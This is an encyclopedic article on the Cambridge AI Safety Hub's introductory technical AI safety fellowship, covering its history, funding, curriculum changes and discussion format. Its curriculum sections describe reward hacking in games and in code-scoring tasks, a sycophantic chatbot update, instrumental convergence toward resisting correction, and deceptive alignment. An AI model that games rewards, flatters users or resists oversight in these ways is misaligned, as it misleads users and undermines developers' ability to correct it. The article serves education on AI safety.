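# The Cambridge AI Safety Hub's introductory technical AI safety fellowship

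## What the fellowship is and where it came from

The introductory technical AI safety fellowship is a part-time course in which small groups meet to discuss readings on technical AI alignment. A facilitator leads each group and answers questions on the readings. The Cambridge AI Safety Hub (CAISH), a network of students and professionals working on AI safety in Cambridge, England, runs the course for people there who want a grounding in the subject before they try to contribute to it. The "fellows" are members of the reading groups and do not hold research posts. CAISH also calls the course its "Intro fellowship" and has run a parallel one on AI policy. Both are distinct from the courses of student groups in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and from the ERA fellowship, a research programme in Cambridge, England.

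Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Developers train modern systems rather than writing their behaviour line by line, largely by rewarding outputs that score well on some measure. A system can learn to score well without doing what the measure was meant to capture. In *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the UK AI Security Institute, the government's testing body for advanced AI, counts avoiding harmful side effects and staying under human control as part of the same problem. It also warns that methods that work on today's models may not work on more capable ones. AI safety is the wider term. The British government uses it for preventing and mitigating harms from AI in general, including deliberate harms, according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026).

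In 2021 a Cambridge student who wanted to learn about AI safety had no obvious place to go. The founders of BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that now runs introductory courses in the field, recall that the important arguments were scattered across the internet and that there were no courses, no career paths and few people to talk to. This is a recruiting organisation's account of its own beginnings, but it does explain why the teaching started in reading groups rather than lectures. CAISH also wants more people to do technical research, and the course is one way to achieve that. In Cambridge AI Safety Hub's *Mission*, its organisers argue that a powerful, misaligned AI could be the greatest threat humanity has faced and that few people work on the problem seriously.

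### From a seminar programme to a local course

The fellowship's format came from Effective Altruism Cambridge, the local group of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. In 2021 the group began a seminar programme on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could match people at most intellectual work. The programme was called AGI Safety Fundamentals, and later AI Safety Fundamentals. It was global from early on, but its organisers also helped set up in-person groups and offered their materials and how-to guides to anyone who wanted to run a version locally.

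The Cambridge fellowship is one local version of a course that many groups use, and it runs in the city where the course began. AISIG's *Signup for our Technical AI Safety course*, a notice from a student group in Groningen in the Netherlands, lists CAISH among the users of the course, alongside groups at Harvard, Oxford, Stanford and Delft.

Effective Altruism Cambridge had an earlier edition of the fellowship under its own name. Joseph Fennell mentions completing its "AGI Safety: Technical Alignment Fellowship" in one line of a biography on the student list for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *MPhil in Ethics of AI, Data and Algorithms (ADA)*. Fennell gives no date and does not say whether the group met in person in Cambridge or online.

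The people who ran the seminar programme then left to do it full time. According to *Announcing BlueDot Impact*, a post from late 2022, the team behind earlier rounds of the AGI safety course and a sister course on alternative proteins created a separate organisation to focus only on courses. They wanted to make the courses more professional and able to take many more people, and had spent the preceding months working with teaching experts on the discussion sessions. According to BlueDot Impact's *About us*, its first AI safety course had 400 participants in 2022. The organisation moved to London in 2023 and moved its headquarters to San Francisco in 2026, by which time it had trained more than 10,000 people.

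CAISH began in September 2022, at almost the same time. *Cambridge AI Safety Hub is looking for full or part time*, a CAISH hiring post from July 2023, lists introductory reading groups that followed the AI Safety Fundamentals curriculum as the group's first activity. So within about a year, BlueDot Impact had taken over the worldwide course and CAISH was running a local, in-person course on the same curriculum. Given the curriculum, the city and the dates, it is fairly safe to infer that CAISH took over the local fellowship from Effective Altruism Cambridge.

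### The host organisation

CAISH works from the Meridian Office, a co-working and meeting space on Sidney Street in central Cambridge. Harrison, a co-director of CAISH, wrote in a February 2025 recruitment post that the Meridian team also gives CAISH operational support and that CAISH's staff are employees of Meridian Impact CIC, a community interest company (a British legal form for businesses with a social purpose).

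The staff is small and changes often. Hannah Erlebach was the only full-time organiser until she stepped down in the summer of 2023, and CAISH advertised for one or more people to replace her. By early 2025 CAISH had two full-time organisers and was seeking a third. Its job application form, *CAISH Full-Time Leadership*, offered roughly £45,000 to £56,000 a year on a contract that ran only to August 2025 but had a strong chance of renewal. Students also help, including Zach Liu, a Cambridge engineering student who ran CAISH's student committee for a couple of years, according to his biography in ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows*.

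Harrison, who had then been in the job for about six months, told applicants that they would be free to run whichever programme they thought would have the most impact, with almost no constraints. This freedom makes the fellowship harder to follow over time. Unlike a university course, which has a syllabus committee and a handbook entry, a course that depends on the judgement of two organisers can change its name, merge into something else or skip a year without leaving much of a record.

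The hub was hiring again in July 2025, when *Join Cambridge AI Safety Hub's Leadership* (Cambridge AI Safety Hub, 2025) advertised for a technical AI safety programme manager at £50,000 to £56,000 pro rata, on a contract of six to twelve months. The manager would help run the research programmes, and would design and lead workshops, a fellowship and lectures for Cambridge students and professionals.

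Much of the money comes from Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, which recommended a grant of £164,884 (about $209,765) for CAISH's events, programmes, fellowships, retreats and salaries. The grant text has no award date, but the funder lists it among grants from October 2024, which suggests it was awarded that autumn. A later version, Open Philanthropy's *Cambridge AI Safety Hub*, was updated in May 2025 and gives the sum as £298,384, or $589,903. Those two figures can't be the same amount, because they imply a pound worth $1.98, against $1.27 in the earlier text. However, the two sterling sums add up to £463,268, which at the earlier exchange rate is within about $600 of the new dollar figure. The £298,384 was therefore most likely an addition, bringing CAISH's total support to about £463,000, though the funder doesn't state this.

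Open Philanthropy also recommended £717,807 over three years for Meridian, so it has supported both the hub and the building the hub works in. The share of either grant that went to the technical fellowship is unknown.

### Its place among CAISH's activities

CAISH's organisers divide their work into early outreach, for people new to the field, and "mid-funnel" research and training, for those who have already decided to pursue it. The fellowship is part of the outreach. Its clearest link to the rest of CAISH's work is the hub's *Membership Application*, which asks applicants for good knowledge of AI safety, "for example by having completed our Intro fellowship". Members attend regular meetings with invited researchers and get priority for desks in the office, a winter workshop, and places on the research programmes and programming bootcamps. The fellowship, a term of reading, can therefore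 help people qualify for membership, though applicants may also have learned the subject elsewhere.

The bootcamps cover material that a reading group cannot. In January 2023, Barnard, Hardie and colleagues ran a nine-day camp with CAISH for people with little or no experience of machine learning. That spring, CAISH ran the two-week course described in *Apply to the Cambridge ML for Alignment Bootcamp (CaMLAB)*. Applicants needed some Python and basic linear algebra.

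CAISH's research programmes come after the introductory fellowship. The main one is MARS, a mentorship scheme that matches students and early-career researchers with experienced ones. A smaller scheme, Cambridge AI Safety Research Assistantships (CASRA), offered fewer than ten paid places at eight hours a week for one term, ideally to students who had completed ARENA, a technical training programme in AI safety, or something equivalent. Someone who had just finished the introductory fellowship would normally need more technical training first.

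The fellowship is one of several ways into research at the Cambridge AI Safety Hub (CAISH). CAISH describes its courses as a "pipeline" into that research, which suggests a closer connection than its recruiting supports. CaMLAB was open to international applicants. For the 2026 round of MARS, CAISH invited computer scientists in Indiana to apply, according to Purdue University's *Cambridge AI Safety Hub Invitation to apply for the Mentorship for Alignment* (2026), as well as mathematicians at Oxford, according to the Oxford Mathematical Institute.

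### When the fellowship has run

Cambridge teaches in three terms of about eight weeks each: Michaelmas in the autumn, Lent in the winter and Easter in the spring. The public record does not show whether an introductory course ran every term, or even every Michaelmas, when new students arrive. Nor does it show whether the fellowship still runs. The last dated statement that CAISH had held introductory technical groups is in the hiring post of July 2023, which covers the academic year 2022–23 without naming a term.

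After that the evidence is indirect. The membership application mentions the UK AI Safety Institute, which the government set up in November 2023, so CAISH was still treating the Intro fellowship as a normal route to membership at some point after that date. *CAISH hiring AI safety policy fellowship facilitators* schedules the policy fellowship in a Lent term, from the week of 5 February to the week of 11 March, probably in 2024, when both dates were Mondays. The same post refers to past participants, so that was not the policy fellowship's first round. CAISH's stated focus is technical research, so it probably kept running the technical fellowship too, but no dated notice of a technical intake that term confirms this.

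The Cambridge AI Safety Hub announced a different introductory course for February and March 2025, the *AI Safety & Strategy Fast Track*. This six-week programme of workshops had a technical and a policy track and required no background in AI. It was aimed at much the same beginners as the fellowship, but it is unclear whether it replaced the fellowship or ran alongside it.

The July 2025 job advertisement mentions a fellowship among the manager's duties, but this does not establish that the introductory fellowship would return in the following academic year. CAISH also uses the term "AI safety fellowship" for MARS, a research programme, in its invitations to that programme.

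There is a fair amount of evidence about introductory teaching in Michaelmas 2025, but none of it mentions the technical fellowship. The hub held a social at the start of term and promised news of that term's courses in *CAISH Start-of-Term Social RSVP*, but didn't name any. Meridian Cambridge's events calendar listed the hub's weekly socials and a joint talk with a biosecurity group. It also listed a "Kick-Off Social for Michaelmas Fellowships!", but Effective Altruism Cambridge hosted that event, and nothing connects those fellowships with the hub. Weekly reading groups might well not appear in a public calendar, so their absence is only weak evidence that they had stopped.

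The calendar does repeatedly list a lecture course. C2D3's *Language Models and Intelligent Agentic Systems*, a notice from the university's centre for data-driven discovery, describes the series as the second edition, with sixteen lectures in the Engineering Department from 14 October to 4 December 2025. *Introducing Meridian Cambridge's new online lecture series* presents it as an introduction to the core ideas of AI safety, starting with how a language model predicts the next word and building up to the risks of advanced systems. A newcomer in 2025 could thus learn from lectures in a university department some of what the 2021 reading groups were meant to teach, though without the weekly discussion.

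CAISH was active in 2026, with more than twenty MARS projects planned for the summer. In August 2026, its entry with Cambridge SU, the students' union, listed educational courses and workshops, the Fast Track, MARS and regular paper discussions, but no introductory fellowship by name. The entry may have been out of date, since it still advertised the Fast Track, whose only dated round was in early 2025. The "educational courses" could include a technical reading group under another name, or the phrase itself could be outdated.

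## What participants study

CAISH appears to have taught from the AI Safety Fundamentals curriculum. The best evidence is its own hiring post, *Cambridge AI Safety Hub is looking for full or part time*, and AISIG also lists CAISH among the course's users. There seems to be no public syllabus for the technical fellowship, although CAISH linked to one for its policy course in *CAISH hiring AI safety policy fellowship facilitators*. The weekly topics below are therefore those of the AI Safety Fundamentals course, and there is no record of which ones CAISH chose.

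CAISH started in September 2022, so its first groups probably used that year's version of Ngo's *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum* or the revision that replaced it in early 2023. They may well have left out the end of the course, since eight weeks of reading followed by several weeks of project work was too much for one Cambridge term.

The Cambridge AI Safety Hub (CAISH) came closest to publishing a topic list with its 2025 Fast Track, which promised workshops on how to reverse engineer neural networks, how to prepare for AI that speeds up research and development, and how formal verification (mathematical proof that software meets a specification) could make AI development safer. The source course has a unit on reverse engineering but has never had one on formal verification, so CAISH's organisers were willing to go beyond its topics, at least for that programme.

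### How the course has changed since 2021

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, designed the course around existing essays, papers and talks. The first half covered the arguments for worrying about advanced AI and the second half covered proposed technical solutions. BlueDot Impact has since rewritten it several times. Ngo's 2021 outline, BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment (2023)*, the twelve-unit course that BlueDot Impact ran from June 2024, and BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety*, its 2026 course, divide the material like this:

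| Unit | Ngo, 2021 | 2023 | June 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Introduction to machine learning (optional) | Introduction to machine learning | | |
| 1 | Artificial general intelligence | Artificial general intelligence | AI and the years ahead | The technical challenge with AI |
| 2 | Goals and misalignment | Reward misspecification and instrumental convergence | What is AI alignment? | Training safer models |
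| 3 | Threat models and types of solutions | Goal misgeneralisation | Reinforcement learning from human (or AI) feedback | Detecting danger |
| 4 | Learning from humans | Task decomposition for scalable oversight | Scalable oversight | Understanding AI |
| 5 | Decomposing tasks for outer alignment | Adversarial techniques for scalable oversight | Robustness, unlearning and control | Minimising harm |
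| 6 | Other paradigms for safety work | Interpretability | Mechanistic interpretability | Start contributing |
| 7 | AI governance | Governance | Technical governance approaches | |
| 8 | Projects | Agent foundations | Contributing to AI safety | |
| 9 onwards | | Careers and projects | Four weeks of project work | |

Coverage of human feedback grew the most. In 2021 it shared a week with several other ways of learning from people, including imitation learning, in which a system copies human behaviour, and inverse reinforcement learning, in which it infers a person's goal from their actions. By 2024 human feedback had its own session, and BlueDot Impact listed the other two among topics the course did not cover. The likely reason is ChatGPT, released in late 2022, which made feedback training the usual way to build a chatbot.

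By contrast, the course had dropped agent foundations by 2024. This is mostly theoretical research, drawing on mathematics and philosophy, into how powerful AI agents might behave. It took up half a week in 2021 and had its own unit in 2023. BlueDot Impact explains that most of the newer course covers experimental work on today's neural networks. It also concedes that future systems may not use similar technology, which is the main argument for keeping the theory.

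The course no longer has a separate week on threat models, which are accounts of how misaligned AI could cause a catastrophe. One of that week's core readings, Paul Christiano's 2019 essay "What failure looks like", is now optional in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 2*. This may have weakened the course. In *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, Jones (2024), who reviewed the course for BlueDot Impact, reports that some facilitators of that round thought it was not clear enough about catastrophic risks. Jones agreed and mainly blamed session 2. One facilitator suggested that the techniques on the course do not help people address the fundamental problems of alignment.

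In June 2024, BlueDot Impact's course also gained a session on robustness (whether safeguards hold up against attempts to get round them), unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a model) and AI control. Jones considered dropping AI control because later sessions did not build on it, but the topic stayed in the course. It appears in the reading list that TAISI, a Toronto group, used in autumn 2025 and described as almost a copy of BlueDot's. TAISI did change the first week to an introduction to large language models. CAISH could also have replaced a week and still accurately described its groups as based on BlueDot's course.

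The 2026 course is shorter, at 30 hours over six days or six weeks. BlueDot Impact expects participants to know the basics of how developers train language models, whereas in 2022 Ngo asked only for some fluency in basic statistics and mathematical notation. The course no longer has a unit on what artificial general intelligence is or when it might arrive, and BlueDot Impact strongly recommends a separate course, AGI Strategy, for the wider context. The unit on detecting danger is largely about evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves. Participants choose Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta and study how that developer tests for safety.

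### How a system can learn the wrong goal

Every version includes the basic argument that training can go wrong even when developers have good intentions. The argument starts from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and training makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely.

In 2016 OpenAI trained a system to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the route. The system learned to hit the same targets repeatedly because this earned more points than finishing the course. BlueDot Impact notes in an article on the limits of human feedback that the system scored 20% higher on average than human players. Researchers call the developers' error of rewarding the wrong thing reward misspecification, or outer misalignment. They call the resulting behaviour specification gaming or reward hacking.

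Goal misgeneralisation, or inner misalignment, is harder to grasp because it can happen even when the reward is correct. Langosco and colleagues, whose 2022 paper was one of Ngo's core readings, demonstrated it with CoinRun, a platform game in which a character has to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the trained agent often ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging obstacles competently. The agent had been rewarded only for getting the coin, but going right had earned the same reward in training, so it could have learned either goal and the researchers could not have told which from its scores.

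Ngo explains that this can happen because the reward changes the system during training, but the system doesn't look the reward up when it acts and instead follows whatever tendencies training left behind. Ngo compares this with evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but produced people who care directly about other things that used to go along with it. In one course exercise, participants explain why it would be wrong to call cases like the boat race goal misgeneralisation. The reason is that the boat did precisely what its reward encouraged. The March 2024 course used the same distinction. In BlueDot Impact's *Template Session Plan* (2024), participants explain a real failure to each other and decide whether it is outer or inner misalignment.

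The course uses instrumental convergence, which Nick Bostrom set out in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, to explain how a wrong goal could lead to something far more dangerous than a boat going in circles. Bostrom argued that a capable system would have reason to protect itself and acquire resources whatever its final goal was, since both would help it succeed. A system with a wrong goal could then come into conflict with people who wanted to correct it.

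Much depends on whether AI systems will have goals of that kind. In his discussion prompts, Ngo asks when it is useful to describe a chess program as having the goal of winning, and whether a system that cared only about the near future would still seek power. These are good questions for beginners to struggle with, because someone who accepts that reward can go wrong may still doubt that it would produce an agent with long-term plans.

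The game experiments are now several years old. The reading list in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 1*, from the newer course, adds a 2025 report by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR found leading models reward hacking by exploiting faults in the scoring code of programming tasks instead of solving the tasks. This is the same problem as in CoastRunners, but in systems that people use for real work.

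### Learning from human preferences

Nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer. Developers therefore show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better, then train a second model, the reward model, to predict the choice. The reward model gives each answer a score, r. The usual formula for turning two scores into a prediction is:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

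Suppose answer A has a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1. The difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1 divided by 1.37 is about 0.73. The model predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. Only the difference matters, so scores of 12 and 11 would give the same result, and equal scores would give 50%.

Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices people made. Developers then use reinforcement learning to train the chatbot to give high-scoring answers. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

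The formula does not account for whether an answer is true. Busy raters might prefer a fluent, confident, wrong answer (A) to a correct but hesitant one (B) 73% of the time. A reward model that had learned their preferences perfectly would then score A one point higher, and further training would push the chatbot towards convincing answers like A. More data from the same raters would not fix this, because the reward model already predicts their choices correctly.

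Something similar reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it agree with almost anything. OpenAI withdrew the update three days later. According to Lambert in *Lecture 9* of a course on RLHF, when a user claimed to feel like a god and a prophet, the model called this "incredibly powerful". OpenAI's measurements had looked good during training.

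The core readings in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 3* are older than that episode. One is about a 2019 accident at OpenAI, when a sign error in the code rewarded a model for the sexually explicit text that raters had marked down. Another is Anthropic's 2022 paper on constitutional AI, a method in which an AI model does much of the judging, guided by a written list of principles. This reduces the need for human raters, but someone still has to choose the principles and check that the AI judge applies them well. The unit also includes a long 2023 survey of RLHF's open problems, so participants read about the method and its criticisms in the same week.

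### Supervising work that people cannot easily check

RLHF requires people who can tell a good answer from a bad one. That becomes difficult when the answer is a long computer program, or a summary of a book the rater has not read. Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise such work, and the course focuses on two of them, task decomposition and debate.

Task decomposition breaks a hard job into pieces that a person can check. *Week 5*, a set of notes on the earlier syllabus, gives the example of a 2021 project in which OpenAI researchers trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise books. The model summarised short passages, then repeatedly combined those summaries into shorter ones until a single summary covered the whole book. A rater could check any summary against the text it was made from without reading the whole book. But some tasks do not split neatly. For example, a summary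 may leave out a clue in chapter 2 because it looks unimportant until chapter 30.

Iterated amplification repeats the idea to build stronger models. A person uses several copies of a model to answer a question that neither could manage alone, and developers then train a new model to give that answer directly. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, calls these steps amplification and distillation in its textbook. The new model can help with a harder question, and the cycle starts again. The new model can also inherit mistakes, so the method depends on people catching them early.

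In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human judge decides between them. The hope is that lying is harder than exposing a lie, so that a judge who could not have found a flaw alone can recognise it once an opponent points it out. The talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes a simple set-up in which the question has only two possible answers and the judge gets feedback on past decisions as a kind of training.

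Some evidence suggests that this helps. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, another talk, reports an experiment in which judges answered questions about a story they could not read. The researchers hired half of New York University's debating team to argue the two sides. Judges did significantly better after a debate than after listening to a single adviser, who might be arguing for the wrong answer, and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. But the experiment covered only one kind of task and used human debaters, so it does not settle what would happen if a much more capable AI argued well for something false.

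The original papers on debate and amplification, both from 2018, were in Ngo's 2021 course and remain core readings in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 4*. The book-summary project is now optional. A newer core reading covers OpenAI's 2023 experiments on "weak-to-strong generalisation", in which a weaker model stood in for humans supervising a system more capable than they are. The researchers trained a strong model on the weaker model's imperfect answers. The strong model often did better than the weaker one, though usually not as well as when it was trained on correct answers.

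### Looking inside a model

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what happens inside a system, whereas the methods above all judge a system by what it produces. A neural network turns its input into long lists of numbers, called activations, and researchers want to know what those numbers represent.

Each neuron contributes one number to the list, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look for features instead. *Superposition & Features*, an online explainer, defines features as directions in the space of activations that correspond to concepts a person can understand. A direction here is a particular pattern across many neurons. Through superposition, a network can store more features than it has neurons by letting these patterns overlap slightly, which works as long as only a few are active at once.

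Researchers can look for a feature by training a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input. For example, they might collect activations from sentences about France and from other sentences, then train the probe to tell them apart. If it succeeds on new sentences, the activations contain that information. However, the model may not be using it, and a probe can find only what the researcher thought to look for.

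Sparse autoencoders avoid the second problem. They are separate networks that learn to rebuild the activations from a large set of possible features, using only a few at a time. Researchers read the passages that activate each feature most strongly and guess what it stands for. They can then test that guess by turning the feature up or down and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. Participants on the March 2024 course browsed features of this kind (Jones, 2024, *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*). Some found the interface confusing until the organisers improved the instructions.

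Interpretability is the hardest part of the course for many people. In the June 2024 round, Jones found that the interpretability session had the highest-rated readings but drew the most complaints, several of them from participants who found the material very tricky. Multiple people asked to spread it over two sessions. A local group with a mixed intake would have good reason to simplify it.

The reading list in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 6* includes "Zoom In", which was also on Ngo's first syllabus. The 2020 article is about how features connect into circuits that carry out small computations. The unit also includes a list of ways interpretability might reduce risk and an essay arguing against nearly all of them. The disagreement is partly about whether researchers could ever understand a model well enough to rule out hidden bad behaviour.

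More recent syllabuses address that question directly. The interpretability readings in *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), by the MIT student group MAIA, include 2025 papers on auditing models for hidden objectives and on the difficulty of evaluating deception detectors, as well as the older work on superposition. MAIA also asks participants to explain why tests become less reliable when a model can recognise that it is being tested. CAISH groups in 2022–23 would have had little published evidence on this to discuss.

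### The Cambridge lecture course

The lecture series "Language Models and Intelligent Agentic Systems" covered much of the same material. The second edition had two one-hour lectures a week. According to C2D3's listing, the ninth lecture covered reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation, after several on training and agents. Later lectures covered deceptive alignment (a model behaving well in training while pursuing a different goal), evaluations and AI control.

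The lectures spend more time than the reading course on how developers build these systems, with whole sessions on the transformer (the design behind modern language models) and on how performance improves with scale. No lecture title mentions debate, scalable oversight or interpretability, although the lecturers may have touched on them. C2D3 expected people attending the lectures to have knowledge from an introductory course in machine learning or statistics, whereas Ngo's curriculum required no machine learning.

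CAISH probably helped to run the first edition. *Edward Young*, a profile from Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP), credits Young with a lecture series on language models and their safety, given at the Engineering Department in partnership with CAISH. *Introducing Meridian Cambridge's new online lecture series* names Young, Jason Brown and Lennie Wells as the three lecturers. The subject and lecturer match, but the profile does not give the series title, and the announcement credits only Meridian and C2D3. C2D3 lists Brown and Wells as organisers of the second edition and Meridian as the body running it, so there is no direct evidence that CAISH was still involved.

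## How the groups, facilitators and selection work

The closest account of how CAISH runs a discussion group is for its policy fellowship. When CAISH advertised for facilitators for Lent term, probably in 2024, it planned groups of five to eight people, meeting weekly for six weeks in the Meridian office. Each facilitator could choose the day and time. CAISH offered two paid hours a week, with dinner, and wanted people who knew the material, could answer questions on it and ideally had taught before. It preferred facilitators who lived in Cambridge but would accept remote ones.

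Earlier participants in the policy fellowship were undergraduates and graduate students. Some were taking master's degrees in AI ethics or technology policy, others studied subjects such as law and economics, and a few had technical backgrounds.

CAISH has not documented the group size, the number of weeks, the pay or the dinner for the technical fellowship. The same small staff ran both courses, so the arrangements were probably similar. Groups of five to eight are also common elsewhere. BlueDot Impact used them for its June 2024 alignment course, and so did OAISI, an AI safety group in Oxford, in early 2025. The mix of students is less likely to have been similar, since a technical course would presumably attract more computer scientists than lawyers.

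Facilitators may work more than the two hours a week they are paid for. Those on the 2021 seminar programme, the fellowship's predecessor, reported spending an average of 2.6 hours a week outside the sessions. If a CAISH group met for most of the two paid hours, its facilitator would have done much of the preparation unpaid. The 2021 organisers offered facilitators an optional £800 for the next round.

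### Inside a session

BlueDot Impact's session plan for its March 2024 course gives a good idea of what happens in a meeting. The session lasts an hour and fifty minutes, and its main activity is an exercise in which participants teach each other. BlueDot Impact kept this kind of exercise for the June 2024 course, and Jones reports that several participants specifically praised it.

Before the session, each participant picks a real case of an AI system going wrong and tells the group which one, so that they don't all prepare the same case. Participants write down what people wanted the system to do, what goal the developers gave it and what it did, as BlueDot Impact's *Teach-swap-explain* sets out. They then decide whether the failure was outer or inner misalignment. If outer, they identify the flaw in the reward, and if inner, they work out what changed between training and use. For example,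 the CoastRunners boat race would count as outer misalignment, and the flaw would be the points for hitting targets.

The meeting opens with questions left over from the reading. Participants spend five minutes writing them in a shared document, two minutes reading each other's and eight minutes discussing them. Next they vote on statements such as "Good AIs will protect us from bad AIs", then pair up to find out where they disagree and which beliefs explain the disagreement. The whole group discusses the results before a short break.

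The teaching exercise takes up most of the second half. The facilitator explains the rules and pairs each person with someone who prepared a different case. One person teaches for seven minutes without notes while the other asks questions, and then they swap. When everyone is back together, the facilitator picks two to four people to explain the case their partner taught them. The session ends with fifteen minutes of written and spoken reflection.

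By then the group has recorded its questions, votes and conclusions in a document, and has classified several real failures as outer or inner misalignment. The facilitator lectures very little, and mostly keeps time, arranges the pairs and draws people into the discussion.

BlueDot Impact argues that the exercise works because people prepare properly when they know a partner will question them, and because everyone gets roughly equal time to speak. This is plausible, and the exercise addresses a weakness of the 2021 programme, whose participants often skipped the exercises because facilitators never asked about them. But the evidence consists of high ratings and general principles from research on learning, and BlueDot Impact doesn't report a comparison with an ordinary discussion. A couple of participants in June 2024 found the repeated formats tedious.

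CAISH's first groups were probably less structured than this. According to BlueDot Impact, the discussion plans in 2022 were just a few open-ended prompts. Facilitators in Cambridge that autumn would have had to plan much of the session themselves, which may be one reason CAISH later looked for people with teaching experience.

Facilitators also have work to do between meetings. In a guide for new facilitators, an experienced one at BlueDot Impact recommends reminding participants about the reading two days ahead and writing out answers to the exercises beforehand, since it is hard to challenge a weak answer without a better one in mind. The facilitator also raises a hand when someone has talked for a minute or two, and steps in if they keep talking. The guide's examples come from a biosecurity course, but the advice would apply equally well to alignment.

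AI Safety Fundamentals' *Why facilitate?* says volunteers will get some training before the course and a structured guide for each week, which they may adapt. In 2021 the training was a one-hour workshop that included role-playing a difficult discussion. It is unclear whether CAISH trained its own facilitators or relied on these materials.

### Reading before the meeting or during it

The BlueDot Impact session only works if people have prepared. BlueDot's March 2024 course allowed two to three hours a week for reading and exercises before each meeting. The facilitator who wrote the guide used to let unprepared people sit in silently, but now asks them to reschedule, because sitting in disrupted the session and they often came unprepared again. Rescheduling is easy on a large online course, where another group meets later in the week, but much harder in a local programme with only a few groups.

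Several university groups avoid the problem by setting no homework. OAISI's participants did all their reading within a two-hour session. BAIST (2024), a group at Brown University, divided its two-hour meetings into about an hour of reading and an hour of discussion. MAIA also assigns no work outside its meetings, which have about ten participants and two facilitators.

When a group reads together during the session, everyone starts the discussion with the text fresh in mind, and students can commit to a course without worrying about falling behind. But this roughly halves the discussion time and limits the reading to what the slower members can finish in an hour. That is a serious restriction for technical papers. Jones found that BlueDot Impact had often underestimated how long its technical readings took, even when people could do them at their own pace. A group that reads in the session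 has to use short extracts or leave out the hardest material.

CAISH has not said whether the technical fellowship set reading in advance. It probably did, because the 2021 version of the course assumed about two hours of reading beforehand and CAISH's Fast Track also set reading in advance.

### Who gets a place

CAISH has not published the technical fellowship's prerequisites, number of applicants, intake size or acceptance rate. The best evidence of how it selects beginners is *AI Safety & Strategy Fast Track*, CAISH's announcement of its 2025 workshop programme.

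The Fast Track was open to students, professionals and academics. Some experience of machine learning was helpful but not required, even on the technical track. CAISH expected participants to spend three to five hours a week on workshops, reading, assignments and social events. All the workshops were in Cambridge, and CAISH offered to consider paying travel costs for people in London who could not otherwise come.

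The main selection came after participants had started. They began with one to three introductory workshops, and had to attend these and complete the assignments satisfactorily to continue. CAISH warned that not everyone would get through. Those who did could choose from more advanced workshops, some involving Python programming, and had to attend at least four to complete the programme.

There is a good case for selecting people this way, because application forms are a poor guide to how they will do. Jones (2024), in *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, compared BlueDot Impact's strongest applicants with the rest of those it admitted. Of the strongest applicants, 14% submitted a high-quality project, against 12% of the others, and 28% missed at most one session, against 30%. Facilitators singled out 11% of the strongest applicants as especially promising, compared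 with 5% of the rest. That difference was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but one significant result out of three comparisons is fairly weak evidence.

Jones suggests that the strongest applicants were keener but also busier. A trial stage like the Fast Track's would at least show whether someone had time for the course, but it might also exclude capable people who had a bad fortnight. CAISH has not reported how many participants the Fast Track's trial removed.

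Reliability matters especially for a course that recruits students. On the March 2024 course, undergraduates attended an average of 5.9 sessions and missed 3.2 they had signed up for, while professionals attended 7.6 and missed 1.8. Jones thinks this is partly because students' timetables change from week to week. Undergraduates in Cambridge could attend more reliably than these figures suggest, because an in-person meeting with dinner may be harder to skip than a video call.

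Harvard's student group, AISST, has published more about its selection than CAISH has. AISST's *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship* reports that over a hundred people apply each semester and that AISST has accepted around half of them. AISST expects applicants to know basic machine learning, including neural networks and reinforcement learning, and may group them by experience. CAISH's acceptance rate could be quite different, since it depends on how many people apply and how many facilitators are available.

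### The 2021 programme and its results

Effective Altruism Cambridge began a structured course in 2021 to bring people up to the level of the city's existing AI safety discussion group. Newcomers to the group often felt out of their depth and left, while experienced members kept having to explain the same ideas.

The organisers first tried the fellowship on ten leaders of AI safety groups, in two groups of five, partly to train them as facilitators. The second round, held online that summer, had 168 participants and 28 facilitators, most of them outside the UK. After an introduction to machine learning, groups of about five met for an hour and a half each week for seven weeks, with about two hours of reading for each meeting. Participants could then spend around ten hours on a project of their own.

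About 260 people applied. The organisers accepted those who fitted the target audience, up to the number their facilitators could take. They ranked participants and facilitators by knowledge of AI safety, machine learning expertise and career stage, then grouped people of similar rank together. The organisers later thought they had probably rejected many good applicants. Their form asked open-ended questions, which put people who gave short answers at a disadvantage.

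About 120 participants, or 71%, attended at least three-quarters of the discussions. Some groups thrived while others dwindled to almost nothing. The 83 people who returned the feedback form, just under half the intake, gave these average ratings:

| Part of the programme | Average rating out of 10 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of recommending it | 8.5 | 1.3 |
| Facilitator | 8.4 | 1.6 |
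| Discussions | 7.8 | 2.1 |
| Speaker events | 7.8 | 1.3 |
| Readings | 7.5 | 1.7 |
| Project | 6.6 | 2.5 |
| Exercises | 5.7 | 2.0 |

Respondents put their chance of pursuing a career in AI safety at 68%, up from 57.5% before the programme. About 42% had become more concerned about the risks from AI and 5% less concerned, while about half had not changed their minds. The 15 facilitators who replied to a separate survey thought that, on average, 1.5 people in their group were at least 80% likely to go into the field.

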